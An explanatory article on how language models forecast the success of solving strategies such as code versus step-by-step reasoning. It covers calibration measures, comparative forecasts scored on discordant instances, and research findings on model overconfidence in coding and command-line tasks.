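# How well language models predict whether a solving strategy will work on a given problem

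## What does a model predict when it predicts that a strategy will work?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually try to solve a problem with any of several strategies. It can answer immediately, reason step by step in words, write and run a program, or call an outside tool such as a calculator or search engine. These strategies fail on different problems, so a model that could predict which ones would work on a given problem could choose a good one, or skip the problem if none would work. How far these predictions can be trusted depends largely on their calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

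Two word-sorting problems show why a general rule can't easily settle the choice between writing code and reasoning in words. The first gives an alphabet in which c and m have moved to the end, and a list of 21 words to sort by it. "Canal" now comes before "cameroon", because m now follows n. The second gives a transcript, in 15 numbered steps, of a model sorting 20 words into ordinary alphabetical order, and asks for the first step that contains a mistake. The transcript's final list wrongly puts "delta" ahead of "daisy". Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, gave both problems to three commercial models of early 2025: Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. Before solving anything, each model rated how likely code was to work compared with reasoning in words. All three models' ratings favored code for the altered alphabet and reasoning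 in words for the transcript.

### Strategies and instances

Chain of thought means reasoning in words before giving an answer. On the altered alphabet, this means writing out the new order and then comparing the words letter by letter, but the habit of using ordinary alphabetical order interferes. Both problems come from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to be difficult for current models. The paper describes a case in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote out an altered alphabet correctly but then sorted the list in ordinary English order.

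Program synthesis means writing a program for the problem and taking its output as the answer. For the altered alphabet, a few lines are enough to list the 26 letters in their new order and call a standard sorting function. The transcript is much harder to check with a program, which would have to parse loose prose and look for omissions as well as misordered pairs. The transcript comes from a collection of model-written transcripts that *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced. In a short example from that collection, the first mistake is that the word "hypochlorite" drops out of the list at the fourth step.

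In direct answering, the model gives the answer with no working. In a tool call, it sends a request to an outside program partway through its answer, reads the result and continues. Strategies can overlap. When Stein and colleagues had Gemini-2.0-Flash solve the benchmark's word-sorting problems by writing programs, only 49% of the programs were non-trivial. A trivial program has the answer typed into it, so the model has in effect reasoned in words and then put the result in code. A forecast that "code will work" is partly a forecast about such cases.

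An instance is a single problem within a task or benchmark. The altered alphabet and the transcript are instances of the same task, so a single rule for that task would assign both the same strategy. Stein and colleagues also had a classifier label problems "algorithmic" if a non-trivial program could solve them. It gave that label to 98% of the word-sorting problems, so choosing a strategy by the label would mean using code for almost the whole task.

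Even a small change to a problem can change which strategy solves it. Kazemi and colleagues wanted a harder version of a task on evaluating expressions such as "(not True) or False", so they made the expressions longer. Accuracy stayed high because the model they were testing against ran each expression in Python. They then replaced some of the "True" clauses with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and running the expression in Python was no longer enough.

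### The target is a success rate

The word-sorting results suggest that whether code suits a problem depends partly on the model solving it. Across the whole task, asking for a program instead of a chain of thought raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's accuracy from 29% to 53% but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 68% to 60%. The models' own ratings can also differ. One olympiad-style problem was to estimate the average number of corners of the smallest convex polygon around 10,000 random points in a circle. A program can simulate this, while reasoning in words needs a formula or a good approximation. o4-mini's ratings favored code, and the other two models' ratings favored words. All three choices could be right, since each concerns a different solver.

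The outcome also depends on chance. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same strategy may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. A forecast should therefore match the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed when the model, the strategy and the sampling settings stay fixed. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) define calibration this way in *Position*. The model states its chance of answering a question correctly before it answers, and they score that number against the share of correct answers in repeated samples for the same question. Stein and colleagues instead ran their models at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. They had one outcome for each problem, so a success rate can be measured only across problems. For example, about 70% of the problems with a forecast of 70% should be solved.

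### Three distinctions

The word "confidence" covers several quantities, and results about one of them do not carry over automatically to another.

**Before or after the attempt.** An advance forecast comes before any work on the problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, each model read only a task's description and estimated its chance of solving the task. After-the-fact confidence concerns an answer that already exists. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt that showed the model the question again with its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

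One intermediate case is *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), in which a model working through a long task estimates, with each action, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far. It predicts the final outcome because a long task may have many acceptable next steps, so there is no clear answer to whether a given step is correct.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates of success before, during and after attempts. The estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished attempt, though not always significantly.

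Reasoning models produce a long hidden chain of thought before they reply, so it is hard to be sure that they make a forecast before attempting the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning allowance of such models to zero when asking for forecasts on short coding tasks, because otherwise a model could solve the entire task in its hidden reasoning and then report on the result. Stein and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, instructing o4-mini, a reasoning model, not to attempt the problem while rating it.

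A model's stated confidence is a probability it writes out, and its implied confidence is what its choice of action suggests it expects. Barkan and colleagues elicited both by offering models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding task and cost $1 for failing it. A risk-neutral model should accept whenever its chance of success is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities. But as the series went on, many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts while their stated forecasts fell only a little, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. Implied confidence therefore reflects other influences as well as expectation. The model that ran logical expressions in Python may have "expected" code to work, or it may only have had a habit of writing code in response to that notation.

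A model can predict whether one strategy will work on its own or how it compares with another, and the rating prompt of Stein and colleagues contains items of both types. In the second of its ten items, the model gives the chance that a first attempt at code would run correctly without debugging. In the tenth, it compares the reliability of code with that of chain of thought. The researchers finally score a comparative forecast, the probability that code is the strategy that succeeds, given that exactly one of the two does. A value of 0.8 should mean that code is right in 80% of these cases and chain of thought in the other 20%. These cases are called discordant instances, and they are the only ones in which the choice of strategy determines whether the problem is solved.

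A strategy can be likely to work and still be the worse choice. Suppose code solves a problem in 90% of attempts and chain of thought in 95%. If the attempts are independent, code is the one that succeeds in only about a third of the cases where exactly one does. On a hard problem where code succeeds 10% of the time and chain of thought 2%, the comparative forecast for code should be about 84%, even though code nearly always fails. A comparative forecast can therefore help someone choose between two strategies, but not decide whether the problem is worth attempting.

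The wording of the tenth item does not quite match the quantity that is scored. A model could be certain that code succeeds 55% of the time and words 50%. If it is asked for the probability that code is more reliable, it should answer close to 100%, but the correct comparative forecast is only about 55%.

### Origins

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) set a clear precedent for the advance forecast in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know", from a question alone, and distinguished it from "P(True)", the probability that a particular answer is correct. To measure the true value of P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and took the share that were right. The estimate changed with context. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the subject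 was placed before the question. P(IK) also depended slightly on which model was answering, not only on how hard the question was for any model. When they compared two models trained on different data, each gave an average of 46% to 48% to questions that it alone answered correctly, and 41% to questions that only the other did.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, studied how models choose between a solution in words and one in code. Each model produced both, and when the answers differed, it compared the two solutions and picked one. On a standard set of school math problems, GPT-4 picked correctly in 73% of the cases where exactly one was right, and ChatGPT in 60%. Codex, an OpenAI model specialized in code, chose the solution in words 72% of the time when it came first and 17% when it came second. This large effect of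 order is another reason to be careful about inferring a model's confidence from its choices.

A model that chooses a strategy before attempting the problem has much less information than one that compares two finished solutions. The comparison can reveal a misread quantity or a gap in the logic, but a forecast can draw only on the problem and whatever the model has learned in training about its own strengths. Forecasting does require only one attempt, whereas the method of Zhao and colleagues requires two attempts and a comparison. To support their expectation that their ratings will work, Stein and colleagues cite the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can estimate whether their answers are correct. That finding is encouraging but indirect, since it concerns an answer already written and involves no rival strategy.

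### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be judged separately on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates, and on discrimination, which is how well they separate successes from failures. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems with a given strategy. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated over the set but can't tell which problems the model will solve. Another forecaster says 95% for each problem the model solves and 85% for each one it fails. This forecaster discriminates perfectly, since every success gets a higher number than every failure, but is badly calibrated because the forecasts average 90% and the success rate is 50%.

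Kadavath and colleagues found a milder version of the second forecaster. They trained a P(IK) estimator only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic. About 93% of the time, it gave a question the model usually got right a higher score than one the model usually got wrong. But on unfamiliar tasks like this one, its scores were often far from the model's actual success rates, and mostly too low.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination if past outcomes are available, because one can learn that "95%" from this forecaster means success and "85%" means failure. The constant forecaster can't be fixed this way because it gives every problem the same number. Calibration also matters when choosing a strategy, even if discrimination is good. Suppose a model's forecasts are 30 points too high for code and 5 points too high for chain of thought. It may rank problems perfectly within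 each strategy. But on a problem where code succeeds 50% of the time and chain of thought 70%, it will forecast 80% for code and 75% for chain of thought, and choose code. If both forecasts had been too high by the same amount, it would have correctly chosen chain of thought.

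## How is calibration measured when there are two strategies?

The standard measures of calibration and discrimination apply to one strategy at a time. In an invented example, a model reads ten problems, predicts its chance of solving each one by writing code, and then attempts each one once.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
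| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model's forecasts average 68% and it solves 60% of the problems, so it is slightly overconfident overall. It also solves problems equally often whether it forecasts a 90% or a 70% chance of success.

### Measures for one strategy

Perfect calibration means that among all cases with forecast p, a share p succeed, whatever p is:

P(success | forecast = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

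*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies this definition to the confidence of image and text classifiers in answers they have already given, but the definition suits advance forecasts equally well. Calibration is separate from accuracy. In one of the paper's comparisons, a 5-layer image classifier's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer classifier was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

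No finite set of results can test the definition exactly, since few cases share any one forecast. Researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the success rate there. A **reliability diagram** plots these pairs, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Of the three points from the ten forecasts, (0.9, 0.75) and (0.2, 0) lie below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and (0.7, 0.75) lies just above it. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains. Here the point furthest from the diagonal, (0.2, 0), comes from only two problems.

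The **expected calibration error** (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between forecast and success rate, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |success rate in bin k − average forecast in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k and n is the total. For the example, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. The result depends on the bins. If one bin holds both the 90% and the 70% forecasts, its average forecast is 80% and its success rate 75%, and the ECE falls to 0.08, because overconfidence in one group now offsets underconfidence in the other. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

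The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each forecast pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The ten squared differences add up to 1.68, so the score is 0.168. The 90% forecast that failed contributes 0.81, nearly half of the total. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. In this example it splits exactly into three parts: 0.018 for miscalibration, plus 0.24 for the unpredictability of outcomes with a 60% success rate, minus 0.09 for the differences in success rate between problems given different forecasts.

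The **AUROC** measures discrimination alone. It compares every success with every failure and counts how often the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = (pairs where the success ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 15 pairs, the two tie in six, and the failure has the higher forecast in three. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 3) / 24 = 0.75. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't require a cutoff above which a forecast counts as a prediction of success.

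Two changes to the forecasts show what each measure detects. The first replaces all ten forecasts with 60%, the overall success rate (or base rate). The second halves every forecast.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.168 | 0.75 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Original, halved | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.75 |

Always forecasting the base rate gives an ECE of zero, because all ten forecasts fall in one bin where forecast and success rate agree. It gives an AUROC of 0.50, because every pair is a tie. By ECE alone, this forecaster beats the original one, even though it can't distinguish successes from failures. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a model can be calibrated even if its predictions are far from the true probabilities. Halving the original forecasts ruins the calibration but keeps their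 order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC.

Real forecasts can show a pattern similar to the halved forecasts, but with overconfidence instead of underconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to forecast its success on open mathematical conjectures and then to attempt them. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between those two averages, because the model was overconfident in every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the base rate and always said 10% would have scored about 0.09. The AUROC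 was 0.714, so the forecasts would still have been somewhat useful for deciding which conjectures to try first.

### The comparative forecast

With two strategies, each problem has two success rates. Let c be the chance that code succeeds on a particular instance and t the chance that reasoning in words succeeds, for a fixed model and fixed settings. If the model tries both, there are four possible outcomes. When the attempts are independent, their probabilities are products:

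| | Words succeed | Words fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Code succeeds** | ct | c(1 − t) |
| **Code fails** | t(1 − c) | (1 − c)(1 − t) |

The top right and bottom left cells contain the discordant instances, and their combined probability is

d = c(1 − t) + t(1 − c)

The comparative forecast should equal the share of this probability that belongs to code:

r = c(1 − t) / [c(1 − t) + t(1 − c)]

Suppose code and words each solve a problem independently, with probabilities c = 0.9 and t = 0.8. The probability that only code works is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that only words work is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If exactly one of them works, the probability that code is the better choice is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. This is the correct comparative forecast, even though code has a 90% chance of working.

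The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Dividing r by 1 − r cancels the denominator and leaves

r / (1 − r) = [c / (1 − c)] / [t / (1 − t)]

The odds that code is the strategy that succeeds are the odds for code divided by the odds for words. In the example, 9 divided by 4 is 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

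log-odds of r = log-odds of c − log-odds of t

Test theory uses the same structure for exams. Under a common model of test scores, if a student answers exactly one of two questions correctly, the odds that it was the first rather than the second depend only on how difficult the two questions are. The student's ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of answering each question correctly, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

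### When errors cancel

Overconfidence can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a model forecasts 90% for code and 80% for words, but the true success rates are 60% and 40%. The forecasts imply odds of 9 for code and 4 for words, while the true odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so the model has inflated both by a factor of six. The true comparative odds are again 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25, which gives r = 0.69. The forecasts give the same comparative odds, 9 / 4 = 2.25, so a comparative forecast calculated from them would be exactly right.

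The errors cancel only if they are equal in log-odds. Errors that are equal in percentage points keep the two strategies in the right order, as long as neither forecast reaches 0% or 100%, but they generally change r. If the model forecasts 90% for code and 70% for words when the true rates are 60% and 40%, both forecasts are 30 points too high, and r is 0.79 instead of 0.69. An error about only one strategy does not cancel. If the model forecasts 90% for code and correctly forecasts 40% for words, r is 0.93.

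Good calibration on the comparison is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on either strategy. A model could correctly predict which strategy is more likely to solve a problem while greatly overestimating the chance that either will. Forecasts that look acceptable separately can also produce a poor comparison, because a small overestimate for one strategy and a small underestimate for the other add up.

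A model asked directly to compare two strategies' chances of success may not base its answer on a separate forecast for each. The cancellation shows only that a model can be overconfident about both strategies without being overconfident about the comparison.

### How much the choice matters

The comparative forecast gives no indication of how much is at stake. Choosing code instead of words raises the chance of solving the problem by c − t. In the table of four outcomes, this is the probability that only code succeeds minus the probability that only words do, since the cell where both succeed counts equally for each strategy. The two probabilities are dr and d(1 − r), so

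c − t = d(2r − 1)

The gain is the probability of a discordant result, multiplied by how far the comparison is from even. Three pairs of success rates with nearly the same r show the difference d can make:

| c | t | Discordant (d) | r | Gain from choosing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.69 | 0.011 |

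The first two rows show the overconfident forecasts and the true rates from the example above. The model's comparative forecast was right, but its forecasts implied only half the true gain from choosing code. In the last row, code is as clearly favored as in the other two, but choosing it adds only about one success in 90 attempts.

Zhao and colleagues built their analysis of choosing between code and words around this difference in success rates. They call the method with the better overall accuracy method 1, and define R as method 2's chance of success on a problem minus method 1's. Let ρ be the probability that the model picks the better method for that problem. Their main result gives the improvement in accuracy over always using method 1. Each problem where method 2 is better adds |R| × ρ, each problem where method 1 is better subtracts |R| × (1 − ρ), and the improvement is the average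 over all problems. A wrong choice therefore lowers accuracy more when the two methods' chances of success are further apart. There is also more to gain from choosing between methods that differ. If a model chooses between two versions of the same method, R is close to zero on almost every problem, and even perfect choices gain little.

They also prove that a model can pick the worse strategy on almost every problem and still be more accurate than if it always used the strategy that is better overall. Suppose code is more accurate than words by 0.1 percentage points on 90 problems out of 100, more accurate by 50 points on five, and less accurate by 50 points on the other five. Code is then slightly better overall. A model that chooses correctly on the ten problems with large differences and wrongly on the other 90 picks the better strategy 10% of the time, but its accuracy is about 2.4 points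 higher than if it always used code. The share of correct choices can therefore be misleading unless the size of each difference is also known.

### What discordant instances leave out

Scoring a comparative forecast only on discordant instances makes the correct answer unambiguous. The outcome is 1 if code succeeded and 0 if words did. All four measures apply unchanged, and the base rate becomes the share of discordant instances on which code succeeded.

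Restricting the measurement to discordant instances, which made up 24.8% of samples across 30 benchmarks in the evaluation by Stein and colleagues, removes most of the data. The excluded samples include problems that both strategies solve, where the choice affects only the resources used, and problems that neither solves, where the useful forecast would have been failure. A model can have excellent comparative calibration without being able to identify which problems fall into these two groups.

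Nobody knows in advance which instances will be discordant, so a user who sees a comparative forecast of 80% for code cannot tell whether the choice has a one-in-two or a one-in-fifty chance of deciding the result. Problems on which both strategies are unreliable also appear in the scored set far more often than their share of the benchmark. Half of all paired attempts are discordant when both success rates are 50%, but only about 3% are when the rates are 99% and 98%. This weighting is reasonable for estimating the gain from choosing well, because that gain is also proportional to d.

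### Why both strategies have to run

Identifying discordant instances requires running both strategies on every problem. An ordinary system runs only the one it chose. If it chose code, you can't tell from its records whether words would have succeeded, so you don't know whether the choice made any difference.

Scoring a comparative forecast against the chosen strategy's success rate would make correct forecasts look miscalibrated. Where c is 0.9 and t is 0.8, code succeeds 90% of the time, so a correct comparative forecast of 69% would look underconfident. On hard problems, code can be the better choice and still nearly always fail, so a correct comparative forecast would look very overconfident.

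When each problem has a result for both strategies, comparing them is what statisticians call a matched-pairs problem. The classic method is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the problems that exactly one strategy solved. Suppose code solves 90 of 100 problems and words solve 80, with 18 solved by code alone and 8 by words alone. A fair coin would split those 26 problems at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact calculation too conservative and favor a variant called mid-p, which gives about 5% here, so the result is borderline by either method, even with 100 problems.

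### Why one run of each is noisy

A single run of each strategy is weak evidence of which is better for an individual problem. If code succeeds with probability c = 0.9 and words with probability t = 0.8, code is the better choice, but words win 8 of every 26 discordant pairs of runs (pairs where only one strategy succeeds). A chooser that correctly picks code every time would be marked wrong in 31% of those pairs. When c and t are equal, chance determines which strategy is marked "right".

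The noise also exaggerates how much a better choice of strategy could raise accuracy. Suppose both strategies have a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently. No forecast could raise accuracy above 50%, because neither strategy is better on any problem. But if each strategy is run once per problem, at least one of them succeeds on about 75% of the problems, which wrongly suggests that good choices could raise accuracy to 75%.

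Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, had to deal with this effect. They compared three ways for a model to answer multiple-choice questions: directly, directly but with some of the network's layers skipped or repeated, and with a chain of thought. On average over seven models, at least one of the three was right on 81.6% of the questions, compared with 69.2% for chain of thought alone. To separate real potential from what they call "sampling luck", they also drew a second, independent answer from each option and counted a run with skipped or repeated layers only if it was right both times. They describe the result as a conservative floor, since a good but not fully reliable option has to succeed twice. An option that is right 90% of the time, for instance, would pass only 81% of the time.

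Repeated runs reduce the noise more directly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated success rates from five samples per problem for a larger model and 50 for smaller ones. If the true rate is 50%, the typical error is about 22 percentage points with five samples and about 7 with 50. r is especially hard to estimate from few runs. A strategy with a true success rate of 80% succeeds in all five runs about a third of the time. Its estimated rate is then 100%, and so is the estimated r, unless the other strategy also succeeded in every run.

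*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much repeated runs help when comparing two models on the same questions. It separates the noise into variation in a model's answers to the same question across runs and variation from the choice of questions. The first was usually larger, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant when their results were treated as unrelated and each model was run once. Comparing the models question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4 points. The same calculation applies to two strategies used by one model.

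Stein and colleagues used temperature zero, which removes most of the visible randomness but not the whole problem. Wang calls lowering the temperature a brittle fix because it works only for exactly the same model, and he counts prompt formatting as another source of noise. Even at temperature zero, a model's single answer may change when a harmless detail of the prompt changes.

A calibration test can be fair even when its labels are noisy. Among many problems with a true r of 0.69, code should win about 69% of the discordant cases, even if each strategy is run only once. But noisy labels increase the number of problems the test needs. A bin of 20 discordant cases with a success rate near 70% has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and if only a quarter of problems are discordant, filling that bin takes around 80 problems. Estimates are least reliable in bins at the ends of the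 scale, which often contain few cases.

### When both strategies fail together

The formula for r assumes that the two attempts are independent. This is reasonable for separate runs on one known problem, because c and t already reflect everything fixed about it, such as confusing wording. It is much less reasonable when c and t are averages over many problems, or estimates for a problem of uncertain difficulty. Some problems are hard for both strategies, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

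As an extreme case, suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of 100 problems, so both strategies fail on them. Code solves the other 90, and words solve 80 of those. The average success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, so the formula gives r = 0.69. But code wins all 10 discordant cases, so the correct comparative forecast is 100%. If the success rates were the same but both strategies failed on only 8 problems, r would be 0.86. The formula's 0.69 assumes independence, under which both would fail on 2 problems.

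The success rates alone therefore do not determine r. If two strategies tend to fail together, a comparative forecast calculated from separate forecasts will be too close to 50%, and equal overconfidence about both strategies will no longer cancel exactly. The formula for the gain, c − t = d(2r − 1), does not require independence, so it still holds as long as d and r come from the actual outcomes. In the answer-key example, d is 0.1 and r is 1, which gives the correct gain of 0.1.

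Two strategies are likely to share failures. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions, and two strategies used by the same model have even more in common, including its knowledge and its reading of the problem. Researchers can avoid assuming that the strategies fail independently by asking for the comparative forecast directly and scoring it against the observed discordant cases, since those counts already reflect any tendency to fail together.

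## Do models know in advance whether an attempt will succeed?

One way to compare strategies is to forecast each one's chance of success separately, so the quality of those forecasts matters. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests determine whether an attempt succeeded. The models in these experiments usually overestimated their chances, but many were still somewhat better than random guessing at predicting which problems they would solve.

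### Single programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested forecasts on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each ask for a short piece of Python. They told the model not to solve the problem yet, and warned that if it predicted success, it might have to solve the problem later, when failure would be "a very costly mistake". They asked "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?", given a single attempt, and allowed only a percentage as the answer. Separately, they had the model write code for the same task.

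The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that each forecast came before any attempt.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, even with the warning about costly mistakes. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each stronger model and AUROC appeared to rise, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. But AUROC started low in the Claude family, and most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did. With only a few models in each family, it is also hard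 to tell whether the Claude trend came from general capability or from something else Anthropic changed between releases.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

A model learns more about a long task as it works, which might improve its forecasts. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, where each task is to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 of these tasks, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated the probability that it would fix the problem with the calls it had left. The researchers told the models that the test measured these estimates, not success at the task. Four of the ten models had hidden reasoning switched on, because no model could finish such a task without using its tools.

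All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but the gap later narrowed because their confidence on the failed tasks kept rising. OpenAI's models got better at telling the two groups apart, except for GPT 5.1 with reasoning on. The reasoning models were no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC.

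Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts moved the other way. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the forecasting copy could read the project's files but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it read the record of the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes).

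Between the first and third checkpoints, the average forecast chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. It fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Claude's average at the third checkpoint was below its true success rate of 27%, but rose to 61% when it reviewed the finished patches.

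The two experiments used different models and tasks. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, models judged their own work in progress, while in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, they read the record of another copy's work. Kaddour and colleagues' prompt also suggested looking for signs of confusion, which may encourage doubt about any unfinished attempt. Claude's swing from 17% to 61% on the same tasks suggests that the probability a model states depends heavily on what it sees and how the question is asked.

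### Can less information help?

On average, the forecasts made before the work and after it were far above the true success rates:

| Model | True success rate | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
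| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which Kaddour and colleagues give for two of the three models. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so most were too close to 100% to rank the tasks well.

Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets, so favoritism toward a model's own patches does not explain the high forecasts made after the work.

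All three models' forecasts had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the later forecasts could draw on the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks reasonable distracts the model from how difficult the task is. In one of their examples, the model had to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, it gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, which it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

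That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't establish that the effect exists. The intervals for forecasts made before and after overlap almost entirely, and none of the differences is statistically significant. If the two sets of forecasts were equally good, the differences for all three models would still have the same sign by chance a quarter of the time, and more often here because the models faced the same 100 tasks. The average difference is 0.05. Detecting a difference that small in a single model would take roughly a thousand tasks with samples this noisy, or somewhat fewer if the two sets of forecasts tend to be wrong about the same tasks.

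GPT's forecasts were less overconfident on average before the work than after it, while Claude's were slightly more overconfident and Gemini's much more so.

### Do hard tasks or wording explain the overconfidence?

Small samples are less of a problem for the finding that the models are overconfident. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate is at most 10 percentage points, and the forecasts the models made before starting work were 35 to 77 points too high. Each model would have scored better by forecasting its true success rate for every task. GPT's Brier score would have been 0.23 instead of 0.33, Claude's 0.20 instead of 0.34, and Gemini's 0.17 instead of 0.77.

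The gap between predicted and actual success rates depends on the benchmark. A forecaster who always predicts 80% is 58 percentage points too high on tasks with a 22% success rate and perfectly calibrated on tasks with an 80% success rate. An experiment that uses only hard tasks therefore can't distinguish a model that always overestimates its success rate from one whose predictions don't change with difficulty.

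*Blind Spots* helps to separate these explanations because its success rates cover a much wider range. It compares GLM-5.2, a large model, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. The researchers estimated success rates from up to 32 attempts at each task, and averaged five forecasts for each. All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks:

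| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overestimate | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate even where it solved nearly three quarters of the tasks, so low success rates don't fully explain the overestimates. The models did lower their forecasts when tasks were harder. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was 20 points lower on the harder benchmark, but its overestimate grew by only three points, so its average forecast must have fallen by about 17 points.

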